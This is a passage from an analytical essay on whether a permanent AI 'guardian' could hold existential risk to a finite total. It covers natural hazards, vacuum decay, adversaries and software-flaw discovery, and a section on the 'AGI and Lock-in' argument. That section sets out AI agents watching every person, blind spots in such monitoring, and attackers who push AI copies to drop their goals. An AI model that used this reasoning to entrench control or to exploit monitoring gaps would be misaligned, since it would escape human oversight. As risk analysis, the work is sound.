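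Flood basalts, which are much larger outpourings of lava, are a more serious threat. They occur roughly every 20 to 30 million years, and geologists have linked them to mass extinctions. Nobody knows how to prevent one, so a guardian would have to shelter people or move some of them off the Earth.

### Exploding stars and passing stars

*A census of OB stars within 1 kpc and the star formation* (2025) estimates that about 2.5 supernovae per billion years occur near the Earth. One within 20 parsecs (65 light years) would destroy the ozone layer and cause a mass extinction. *Mass extinctions and supernova explosions* (2016) reports an estimate of one every 75 to 150 million years within only 10 parsecs, so the rate is uncertain at least severalfold. It also varies as the Sun moves through the galaxy. A guardian could prepare by watching every massive star nearby, since these are the stars that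 explode.

Gamma-ray bursts are narrow beams of radiation that can do similar damage from much farther away. In *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*, Thomas, Jackman and colleagues modelled a ten-second burst from within 2,000 parsecs. Ozone fell by 35% on average, and significant losses lasted for more than five years. *Is there anybody out there?* (2017) gives a 91% ozone loss for the same dose of radiation, but still concludes that a burst is very unlikely to remove all life from an Earth-like planet.

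Estimates of the rate of dangerous gamma-ray bursts range from one every 170 million years, in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' list, to one every 2 billion years. *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018) cites two estimates in between, including one of about a 50% chance of a lethal burst in the past billion years. The beam travels at the speed of light, so nobody would see the explosion before the radiation arrived. But much of the harm would come later, from sunlight passing through the damaged ozone layer, and people could stay under cover while the guardian grew food indoors.

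A passing star could disrupt the Earth's orbit. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) ran several thousand simulations of the next 5 billion years and found about a 0.2% chance that the Earth collides with another planet or leaves the solar system. In *Future trajectories of the Solar System*, Raymond, Kaib and colleagues (2023) also list falling into the Sun and capture by the passing star as possible outcomes. A guardian would have time to move people elsewhere, because these events are slow. In one simulation, the star that broke up the inner solar system was moving at 38 km per second, so it would take about 25,000 years to cover the last parsec.

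### How far defences could lower the risk

The table uses the highest rates above and treats every event as fatal. This is too pessimistic. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live. The last column assumes that the defence fails once in 1,000 events, an invented figure.

| Hazard | Chance per century without defence | Main defence | Chance per century with defence |
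|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of about 10 km | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | deflection | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Long-period comet over 1 km in radius | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | deflection at short notice, shelter | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Flood basalt | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | shelter, leaving the Earth | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Nearby supernova | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | prediction, shelter | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gamma-ray burst | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | shelter | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Passing star | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | prediction, leaving the solar system | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

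Without defences, the combined risk from these hazards is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per century. That leaves a 92% chance of surviving a million years but practically no chance of surviving a billion. With defences, the combined risk is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per century, which would use up roughly four-fifths of a 10% risk budget over a billion years.

Living in several star systems could lower the risk much further. Suppose that each system faces a hazard of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per century and that the guardian takes 100 centuries to resettle one that is lost. At any given time, each system then has a chance of 8 × 10⁻⁴ of being empty. Humanity dies out if the last inhabited system is lost while all the others are empty. With N systems, the chance of this per century is about

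N × (8 × 10⁻⁶) × (8 × 10⁻⁴)^(N−1)

Two systems reduce the risk to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ without any other defence. Four reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is low enough to keep the cumulative probability of failure within 10% over a hundred trillion years.

*AGI and Lock-in* reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion about AI civilisations for different reasons. Redundant copies would protect such a civilisation from any local disaster. Impacts and eruptions become global disasters mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Biological pathogens can't infect machines, and a digital plague would be unlikely to evolve by accident, because error correction removes the copying errors that evolution needs. An impact large enough to melt the Earth's surface would still be dangerous, but such impacts are extremely rare,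 and by then the civilisation would probably be able to deflect the object or have already spread into space.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to a guardian. A guardian would have failed if everyone it was protecting died, even if it survived in its bunkers. People need food and air and can catch diseases, so the guardian would have to shelter a living population as well as its own hardware.

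The paper's discussion of natural disasters also leaves out flood basalts, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and passing stars. This omission matters because the paper suggests that a civilisation could settle a few star systems only a few light years apart, and one supernova or gamma-ray burst could strike them all, a common-cause failure. The systems would need to be more than 130 light years apart to avoid being hit by the same supernova. Avoiding a shared gamma-ray burst could require separations of thousands of light years, so shelters are probably a better defence against those bursts.

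*AGI and Lock-in* makes an exception for events that disrupt the whole universe. Its authors know of none that standard cosmology predicts, but particle physics may predict one.

### Vacuum decay

Quantum fields fill all of space, and the vacuum is the state they are in when no particles are present. One of them, the Higgs field, gives other particles their mass. Its energy depends on its value, much as a ball's height depends on where it lies in a hilly landscape. The field is now at the bottom of a valley. If a deeper valley exists elsewhere, the vacuum is metastable, meaning it is stable against small disturbances but can still change. Quantum mechanics allows the field in a tiny region of space to tunnel through the hill into the deeper valley, even without enough energy to go over it.

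That region is a growing bubble of "true vacuum". Its wall approaches the speed of light almost immediately, according to the calculation in *False vacuum decay* (2022). Inside, particles and forces would behave differently, and nothing made of ordinary atoms could be expected to survive.

None of the defences against other hazards would help against vacuum decay. The wall of a bubble that formed 10 billion light years away would arrive much less than a millisecond after the first light from it, according to *New physics beyond the standard model of particle physics and parallel universes*, so there would be no useful warning. A shelter would not help because it would be made of matter that depends on the present vacuum. Nobody knows how to stop a bubble or make the present vacuum more stable.

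Whether a deeper valley exists depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. A heavier top quark weakens the Higgs field's interaction with itself more at high energies, and a deeper valley exists if the strength of that interaction becomes negative. Steudtner (2024), in *Stability of the Higgs Potential in the Standard Model and Beyond*, calculates that the vacuum is completely stable if the top quark's mass is below 171.1 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). One type of measurement gives 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which is 1.9 standard errors above this limit. Another gives 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, which is 5.1 standard errors above it, but relies on simulations that could shift the result by about 0.5 GeV. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the limit higher, at 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, and *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also finds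 that current measurements cannot rule out a stable vacuum.

### How long a metastable vacuum would last

*Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) calculates that, if the vacuum is metastable, it has a lifetime of about 10¹⁶¹ years under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. The 95% range is 10⁶⁵ to 10¹³⁸³ years. It is wide because the decay rate depends exponentially on quantities such as the top quark's mass, so small errors in these change the result enormously.

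The more useful figure for a guardian is the chance that a bubble reaches a given place. Andreassen and colleagues put the chance that one would have reached us by now at about 10⁻⁶⁰⁶. Spread over the 138 million centuries since the Big Bang, that is roughly 10⁻⁶¹⁴ per century. At the unfavourable end of the 95% range, the chance is about 10⁻²²⁸ per century, still far below the 10⁻⁹⁹ that a 10% risk budget allows over 10¹⁰⁰ years.

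Chigusa, Moroi and Shoji (2018), in *Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in the Standard Model and Beyond*, independently found a decay rate of about 10⁻⁵⁸² per billion years in a cube a billion parsecs wide. In the same units, Andreassen and colleagues' rate is about 10⁻⁶⁰⁹. The two differ by a factor of 10²⁷, but both have errors of hundreds in the exponent.

These errors don't include the possibility that the Standard Model is incomplete. Unknown particles or quantum gravity could let the vacuum decay in other ways, and Andreassen and colleagues say that allowing for this leaves no sensible way to set a minimum lifetime. In the dark matter model studied in *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025), for example, the vacuum would have decayed before now unless further new physics protected it. Steudtner shows that several kinds of new particle could instead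 make the vacuum completely stable.

Observation sets only a weak limit on the risk of vacuum collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an average interval of more than a billion years between collapses, which means a hazard below 10⁻⁷ per century. Only theory supports a figure as low as 10⁻⁶¹⁴.

Physicists disagree about how far to trust the Standard Model's prediction that the vacuum is metastable. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 experts how likely the vacuum is to be metastable and received 20 answers, averaging 45.6%. The answers fell into three groups. Seven physicists, who mostly trusted the prediction, answered between 70% and 95%. Another seven, many of whom expected new physics to alter the prediction, answered 10% or less. The other six said 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know. Jess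 Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, worked on the survey, which also asked whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay.

Over a finite future, this uncertainty has a limited effect on the chance of survival. As with the two possible kinds of guardian earlier, one should average the survival probabilities, not the hazard rates. Suppose an observer gives 1% credence to a hazard of 10⁻⁷ per century and otherwise accepts the Standard Model's figure. Vacuum decay then lowers the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points over a billion years, and by the maximum of 1 percentage point over a hundred trillion years.

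### Can dispersal outrun a bubble?

Colonizing many star systems in one galaxy would not protect against vacuum decay, because a bubble would cross the Milky Way in roughly 100,000 years. Dispersal helps only if the colonies are so far apart that the expansion of space prevents any single bubble from reaching them all. If the expansion continues to accelerate, colonies in galaxies that are distant enough will eventually be that far apart.

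But colonies that no bubble can connect can't send help to each other either, since a rescue ship is slower than a bubble. A lost region therefore stays lost. If each of N isolated regions has the same constant hazard h, the average time until the last one is lost is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/h

For a million regions, the sum in brackets is only about 14.4, so a million isolated regions last on average about 14 times as long as one. Once a single region is left, the hazard is back at h. Dispersal is far more effective over spans much shorter than 1/h, where extra regions help as much as extra independent copies do.

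### Three meanings of "irreducible"

A natural hazard sets a lower limit on risk only if the guardian can't permanently reduce the risk from that hazard below some positive level. This depends on what measures the guardian may use.

- A hazard is *irreducible with known means* if nothing people now know how to build can bring it below that level.
- It is *irreducible by any dispersal* if spreading people and copies through space, however widely, can't do so.
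- It is *irreducible with any physically possible means* if nothing the laws of physics allow, including dispersal, can do so.

A hazard that is irreducible with any physically possible means is also irreducible in the other two senses, but the reverse doesn't hold. Flood basalts may be irreducible with known means for people confined to the Earth, but people living around other stars would be safe from them. Dispersal wouldn't protect anyone from a Big Crunch, because it would reach everywhere.

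No known means can reduce the risk of vacuum decay, if it can happen at all. Dispersal can't reduce the risk permanently if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the hazard returns to its old level as the isolated regions disappear. Whether any physically possible means could reduce it depends on physics at energies that no experiment has reached. If none could, no guardian could last for ever, but at the Standard Model's decay rate the lower limit on risk would be too small to matter over any finite span considered here.

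## Why adversaries may keep the risk from falling

Asteroids and exploding stars don't respond to a guardian's defences, but an adversary would. An adversary here is any person, AI system or civilisation that tries to disable the guardian or take control of it. If the guardian fixes one weakness, the adversary can look for another, so the hazard rate may stay level or rise even as the defences improve.

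### How an attack differs from an accident

Attackers target a system's weakest point, unlike accidents, which strike strong and weak points alike. Suppose that only one of a million possible inputs would crash the guardian's software. A random input would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, but an attacker who works out which input is fatal needs to send only that one. The failure rate in normal use is therefore a poor guide to how soon an attack would succeed, which depends on how hard the fatal input is to find.

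Attackers also learn from their failures. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to attack the guardian and only one works. If attackers choose at random each time, every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the first 1,000 attempts have a 37% chance of all failing. An attacker who never repeats a failed attempt also starts at 0.1%, but after 900 failures only 100 options remain, so the next attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 990 failures, the chance is 10%. An observer who applied the rule of succession to the same record would estimate the risk at about 0.1% both after 900 failures and after 990, and would lower that estimate slightly after each failed attack.

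Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the period between a program's release and the disclosure of its first few security flaws. They found that this initial quiet period depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the system. A guardian's clean record may likewise mean that its adversaries don't know it well yet, or that none has tried to attack. If a rival spends a thousand years gathering strength before it attacks, the guardian's record stays clean for all that time.

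It is even less safe to assume that copies fail independently. In the earlier example with five copies, 1% of accidental failures hit all five at once. But an attacker can search specifically for flaws that affect every copy. In the beta-factor model, the shared fraction β is then close to 1, and five copies are hardly safer than one.

Using different designs makes an attacker's job harder, because the attacker must find a separate flaw in each. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding one in each of five unrelated designs, the chance of defeating all five is 1 in 100,000. But an attacker who gets better at finding flaws has a better chance against every design. If the chance per design rises to 50%, the chance of defeating all five rises to about 3%, more than 3,000 times higher.

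A guardian can deter adversaries, bargain with them, keep them poor or prevent them from arising, which it cannot do with asteroids.

### A race between attack and defence

The earlier example of technology and safety policy from Trammell and Aschenbrenner can be adapted to describe a race between attackers and a guardian. They don't discuss attackers themselves. In the adapted version, the guardian's vulnerability falls as (1 + t)⁻², where t is time in centuries, and the strength of attacks grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. The hazard rate is the product of the two, multiplied by its starting value h₀:

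h(t) = h₀ × (1 + t)^(k−2)

The total hazard over an endless future is h₀/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With a starting hazard h₀ of 0.1% per century and k = 0.5, the total is 0.2%. The table shows the chance of survival for this and other values of k.

| Growth of attack strength | A million years | A billion years | A hundred trillion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (no growth) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
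| k = 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| k = 1 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.3% | zero |
| k = 1.5 | 82% | 0.2% | practically zero | zero |
| k = 2 | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero | practically zero | zero |

The hazard rate keeps falling in every row except the last, so in that sense defence is winning. With k = 1.5, the rate falls by a factor of more than 3,000 over a billion years, yet the guardian has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting that long. For the guardian to have some chance of lasting for ever, defence has to be ahead by more than one power of time. If vulnerability falls as (1 + t)^(−d), k must be less than d − 1.

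If both sides improve exponentially, the total hazard is finite as long as the defence keeps a steady lead, but a narrow lead is risky because a small, hard-to-measure difference in speed can reverse the outcome. If vulnerability halves every 10 centuries and attack strength doubles every 11, the hazard rate halves every 110 centuries. From the same starting hazard, the total is about 0.16 and the chance of never failing is 85%. If the two figures are swapped, the hazard rate doubles every 110 centuries and the total reaches 1 after about 32,000 years.

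Smooth curves make the defence look too strong, since attack strength would probably jump whenever someone invented a new kind of weapon. The exponent k also depends partly on how many resources the guardian lets its rivals have.

### Whether software becomes safer with age

Researchers have measured a race of this kind in software security, where attackers and defenders both search for flaws. If a program has a limited number of security flaws and its developers fix each one they find, new discoveries should become rarer. Rescorla tested this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that the discovery rate in a given piece of software stays constant for long periods. Only one of the four operating systems studied showed a decline, and other factors could have explained it.

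Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for a decline in flaw reports where they thought it most likely, in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years back to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, but the decline was slow, and finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years.

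It matters how fast the rate of discovery falls, not only that it falls. Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard models of how software improves, and only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests. In that model, the rate eventually falls as c/t, which is slow enough that the total number of flaws found grows without limit. They estimated that the rate fell from 0.051 old flaws a day to 0.024. Extended to a century, the curve would still give about one old flaw a year. Seven years of data can't support such a long forecast, but they show no sign of the faster decline a guardian would need.

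*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added 9 years of data on the web browser Firefox. Known flaws per line of code fell in almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox showed a similar trend. But newly written code did not become reliably safer, so every release could add new flaws. The newest releases may also look better than they are, because a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws went unrepaired for more than seven years. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general tendency for security bugs to increase or decrease across a wider range of projects.

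All of these studies count the flaws people found, and that number depends on how hard and how skilfully they looked. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they couldn't correct for this. Searches became much more powerful in 2026. Anthropic reported in April that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. It must date from about 1999, so it was present but unreported for most of the period covered by each OpenBSD study.

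Firefox gives a rough measure of how much the number of flaws found depends on who is searching. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Mozilla, the browser's developer, first scanned it with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs. The scan with Mythos then led to 271 more fixes in one release. Shi and colleagues had counted 1,630 Firefox flaws in nine years, so 271 was about a year and a half's worth at the old pace. Anyone extrapolating from the declining trend would have badly underestimated how many flaws were left.

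Mozilla nevertheless took the result as good news for defenders. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of these bugs, which suggests the model was faster and more thorough than people but had not discovered a new kind of flaw. Holley considered it unrealistic to eliminate attacks altogether and aimed instead to make them extremely expensive. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

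Having a finite number of flaws helps a guardian only if it finds nearly all of them before its enemies do. Suppose its software contains 1,000 flaws, any one of which would be fatal if an attacker exploited it, and each side discovers every flaw at a random time. If the guardian searches m times as fast as the attacker, the attacker finds a given flaw first with probability 1/(m + 1). Even if the guardian searched ten times as fast, the attacker would find about 91 of the 1,000 first. To keep the chance of the attacker finding even one first to 10%, the guardian would have to search about 9,500 times as fast. It could do better by searching in private before it starts operating, but every later change to its code could introduce more flaws.

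### Constant extinction in evolution

Biological evolution offers a much longer record of competition. In *A New Evolutionary Law*, the biologist Leigh Van Valen (1973) plotted how many groups of related organisms, such as genera and families, had survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to straight lines, which suggested that a group's risk of extinction did not depend on how long it had already existed. Some kinds of organism did have higher extinction rates than others.

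Van Valen explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. Much of a species' environment consists of other species, which also keep evolving. Each improvement in one species makes life harder for its competitors, prey or parasites, so none of them gains lasting safety. A guardian whose adversaries kept adapting in this way would face a constant hazard, so it would be certain to fail in an endless future.

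Later tests gave mixed results. *The Red Queen Revisited* (Finnegan, Payne and Wang, 2008) found that young genera of marine animals were generally more likely to die out than old ones. *Is Extinction Age Dependent?* (Doran, Arnold and colleagues, 2006) found that risk rose with age in planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms with an unusually good fossil record. A risk that falls with age doesn't prove that surviving groups improved, because groups that were robust from the start would come to outnumber the fragile ones, as with the mixed hazard rates described earlier.

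The analogy between Van Valen's law and a guardian is weak. Random changes in climate could produce the constant extinction rate the law describes without any arms race, and no species has ever been able to stop its competitors from evolving. The law is a reason not to assume that a guardian becomes safer from competitors just because it has aged, but it doesn't show what would happen to a guardian that could end the competition.

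### The case that nobody could overthrow a dominant guardian

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could do exactly that. The argument starts from three premises:

1. The institution has military and economic dominance that nobody can contest.
2. It can produce any number of AI agents that are at least as capable as humans and remain loyal to its goals.
3. These agents try to survive and to keep control for as long as possible.

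Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. Loyal AI agents could do every job on which the institution's survival depends, so opponents could not bring it down by going on strike and would have to do something actively harmful. The institution could make enough loyal agents to assign at least one to watch every person and every disloyal AI system. A serious plot would need a long sequence of visibly dangerous actions, so the watchers would very probably catch it. The plotters would also have to cause destruction on a worldwide scale, because everything important would exist in many places.

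So much surveillance would be expensive today, but the cost would not stay prohibitive for long. The paper estimates that in 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slow end of that range, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after two decades.

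Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that much less control would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or military strength comparable to its own, and from leaving for regions of space it doesn't govern. It could allow free speech and even let people vote to change the system, because it can prevent a revolution without making the population powerless.

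The argument rests mainly on its claim about long plots, which assumes that the chances of catching each step are independent. Suppose that a plot needs ten steps and that the watchers have a 90% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, one plot in 10 billion succeeds. With 10,000 plots per century, the chance of failure is one in a million per century, which makes survival likely over a million years but not over a billion. Now suppose that one plot in a million falls in a blind spot that hides all ten steps. The risk rises to about 1% per century, and the guardian would probably fail within about 10,000 years. The paper replies that the institution could adapt whenever it noticed a mistake, but this doesn't address the plots that matter most, which are the ones it fails to notice.

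If the premises hold, though, the institution can keep k in the race model close to zero, because rivals that can't accumulate weapons or computing power can't steadily strengthen their attacks. It is unclear whether the premises can hold for billions of years.

### Loyalty and rivals inside the borders

The most demanding premise is that the agents stay loyal. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI reliable goals, but enough time and effort could produce an adequate solution. An AI might also store its values as many overlapping habits of thought, as humans seem to, and new experiences could then shift them.

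The paper proposes several remedies for such drift. The institution could start a fresh copy of an AI from its original state for every important decision, let many copies with different backgrounds vote, or keep its AIs away from arguments that unsettle them. The paper concludes that an institution could more likely than not remove the internal sources of drift almost entirely, but a permanent guardian needs much better odds than that. Any chance that lasting loyalty is impossible limits the guardian's odds of permanent success, just as any chance that it was activated with the wrong goal does.

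Voting removes random drift, but an attacker would try to push every copy in the same direction. If certain information or arguments could make the agents abandon their goals, the attacker would search for them and deliver them to as many copies as possible. Fresh copies would be just as vulnerable. Shielding the agents from new ideas could prevent this, but would also make them worse at understanding new threats.

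Rivals inside the borders may also be more capable than their watchers. The paper concedes that an AI may be unable to judge the actions of another AI that is much better at some task. The institution might therefore have to stay at the forefront of AI technology, possibly by banning any AI better than its own. If its most loyal agents were not the most capable ones, then for as long as it lasted it would have to keep everyone's technology below the level that would outclass them.

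A guardian has less freedom to remove opponents than the paper's institution, which could in principle replace the whole population with loyal agents, though the paper says this goes wildly beyond what stability requires. A guardian that did this would destroy what it exists to protect, so it must always live with a population it doesn't fully control. If people can change the guardian's goals to correct mistakes, an attacker may be able to abuse that power by deceiving or impersonating the people who hold it.

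Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control is needed. They worry that in a centralised world, a single hack could cause worldwide problems that a decentralised world would avoid. The 2026 discoveries partly support this worry by showing that widely trusted software can contain serious flaws for decades. But they also suggest that whoever has the strongest AI will find most of the flaws first, and a dominant guardian would have the strongest AI by assumption.

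### Colonies beyond timely control

Distance weakens the guardian's control even if nothing is wrong with its agents. If a colony 1,000 light years away rebels, the guardian won't know for 1,000 years, and its response will take at least another 1,000 to arrive, so the rebels have at least 2,000 years to build weapons. A repair for a newly discovered software flaw would also take 1,000 years to reach the colony, which would not meet Schneier's condition that repairs be fast.

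Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some dangers might be able to destroy a civilisation that spans a whole galaxy. If many independent civilisations could each unleash one of these dangers, somebody almost certainly would eventually, unless an extremely widespread and effective system of government prevented it.

Stone's sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), describes the four dangers that worry Stone most:

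- an experiment or weapon that triggers vacuum decay, which might need at least the energy of a star;
- self-replicating spacecraft that spread through the galaxy and attack every civilisation they find;
- an idea so contagious and harmful that it topples civilisations or makes them give up their moral goals;
- travel faster than light, if it is possible, which could allow attacks that nobody can detect in advance.

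All four are speculative. Stone's estimate of the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies between 20% and 70% "depending on the day".

The sequel quotes a reply by Ord that puts the problem in terms of hazard rates. For dangers without a defence, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. To keep the chance of disaster to 10% over a billion years, each system would need a hazard below about 10⁻¹⁹ per century.

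Settling more systems still protects against natural disasters, so the total risk is lowest at some intermediate number of systems. In the earlier example, four star systems reduced the natural risk to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per century. Suppose each system also has a 10⁻¹² chance per century of starting a disaster that destroys them all. The total risk per century is then about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with three systems, 4 × 10⁻¹² with four, 5 × 10⁻¹² with five and 10% with 100 billion. Ord likewise expects security to rise as civilisation expands, then fall once the expansion is very large.

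*AGI and Lock-in* is more optimistic about distant colonies. If each expedition sets out with the same perfectly preserved goals, the colonies can stay faithful to them without communicating, and can settle later differences by a procedure fixed in advance. The sequel similarly suggests sending the same AI systems everywhere so that all colonies behave predictably. But this works only if stable loyalty holds in every colony at once. With 100 billion colonies, even a one-in-a-billion chance that an expedition's goals go wrong would produce about 100 hostile colonies.

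The danger from 100 hostile colonies depends on whether weapons favour attack or defence. If a settled system can defend itself against any attacker of similar strength, the guardian loses 100 systems and keeps the rest. If one attacker can destroy the galaxy, a single hostile colony is enough for the guardian to fail. Stone expects fundamental physics to favour defence in space, although it is hard to say by how much. Clouds of debris around a star system, for instance, might destroy anything approaching at nearly the speed of light, but there is no comparable defence against vacuum decay.

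The sequel also considers limiting each civilisation to less energy than it would need to start such a disaster, with a powerful enforcer to uphold the limit. The enforcer would be much like a guardian, and Stone lists the same ways it could fail, including corruption, drifting values and starting the disaster itself. An agreement among neighbours to contain anyone who exceeded the limit would avoid a single point of failure, but a few civilisations could break it by combining their resources. If neither could uphold the limit, Stone suggests building monitoring into every civilisation's infrastructure, which could reveal preparations for a disaster long before anyone builds the necessary equipment.

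Stone considers moral convergence one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. If advanced civilisations tend to reach similar conclusions about what matters, few would risk destroying everything. But over billions of years and billions of civilisations, a few exceptions could be enough to cause that destruction.

### Alien civilisations

The argument from dominance has one explicit exception, which is an alien civilisation. The guardian would have had no chance to limit that civilisation's growth before they met, so it could already be as strong as the guardian or stronger. Stone notes that an enforcer would then have to dominate or negotiate with beings who share neither its history nor its values.

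Humanity may not meet another civilisation for a very long time, but a permanent guardian would have to last that long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a 2022 model by Tristan Cook, which predicts that humanity will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated that an expanding humanity could meet another expanding civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They reasoned that humans appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, which would make sense if expanding civilisations will soon fill the space where later ones could have arisen. Both estimates make contact unlikely within a million years, but they differ on how likely it is within a billion. No alien civilisation has been observed against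 which to test either estimate.

The first meeting would be mostly a transition risk. If the guardian survived it, the powerful neighbour would then be a state risk. The size of that risk again depends on whether weapons favour attack. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, each side could keep its existing territory indefinitely if nobody could threaten an occupied region.

The expansion of space may eventually end the danger from outside. Once the nearest few dozen galaxies are cut off from the rest, about 150 billion years from now, no outsider can reach an institution that governs them all. That hazard would accumulate over at most 1.5 billion centuries and so stay finite. If two civilisations share those galaxies by then, expansion will never separate them.

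## What accident records in mature technologies show

Several industries have counted their accidents for decades. No guardian has a record to study, but these counts give some idea of whether learning can lower a hazard rate fast enough to keep the total hazard finite.

### Half a century of safer flying

The strongest evidence comes from commercial aviation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT compared deaths in commercial air travel, from accidents and deliberate attacks, with the number of passenger boardings. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their results.

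| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times, in about 7 years |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every decade. Barnett remarked that the chance of dying keeps dropping, though one might expect some irreducible level of risk.

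If a guardian's hazard started at 1% per century and halved every ten years, about as fast as the risk of flying has fallen, its total hazard over an endless future would be about 0.14%. But the guardian would have to keep improving for much longer than aviation has. The risk of flying has halved a little over five times since the 1970s, and by the earlier calculation the guardian needs 21 halvings before its hazard is low enough for a billion years.

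Part of the remaining risk in aviation comes from countries with weaker safety records. In the least safe group of countries, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as in the safest group. In an earlier MIT News article, Barnett said that the higher-risk countries now have roughly the risk that the safest ones had 40 to 50 years ago. These countries can improve by copying what already works elsewhere, but a guardian would have nobody to copy.

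A single year shows almost nothing about the trend. Barnett counted 12 deaths in air travel in 2017 and 473 in 2018. *Aviation Safety* (Barnett, 2020) notes that the 2017 figures alone would suggest that fatal accidents were about to disappear. The airline association IATA (2026) reported 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a lower rate than in 2024 but slightly above the average for 2021 to 2025. Eight of the accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died, about twice the five-year average.

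Even these counts depend on definitions. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents and 67 deaths on board for the same year. It covers only jets, and it leaves out the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. An observer who applied the same rule to a guardian would leave out any failure whose cause had not been determined.

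### Risk per flight and accidents per year

A lower risk per flight leads to fewer accidents only if the risk falls faster than the number of flights grows. According to Boeing, the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade, while departures were 22% higher. The number of fatal accidents therefore fell by about half, to 0.40 × 1.22 ≈ 0.49 of its earlier level.

If the risk per flight falls by a fraction r each year and traffic grows by a fraction g, the yearly number of accidents is multiplied by (1 − r)(1 + g). The total over all future years is finite only if this product is below 1. IATA's five-year average was one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of about 5% a year. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) forecasts long-term growth in passenger traffic of around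 3.6% a year. If flights also grew at that rate and the risk per flight kept falling by 5% a year, the number of fatal accidents would fall by about 1.7% a year. Starting from the recent average of six a year, the total over all future years would be roughly 360. If traffic grew by 5.5% a year instead, the yearly number would never fall and the total would be infinite.

By the same arithmetic, if a guardian makes more decisions each century, its risk per century falls only if its risk per decision falls faster than the number of decisions grows. An industry can survive 360 more accidents, but a guardian with a total hazard of 360 would have no realistic chance of lasting.

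### Nuclear power

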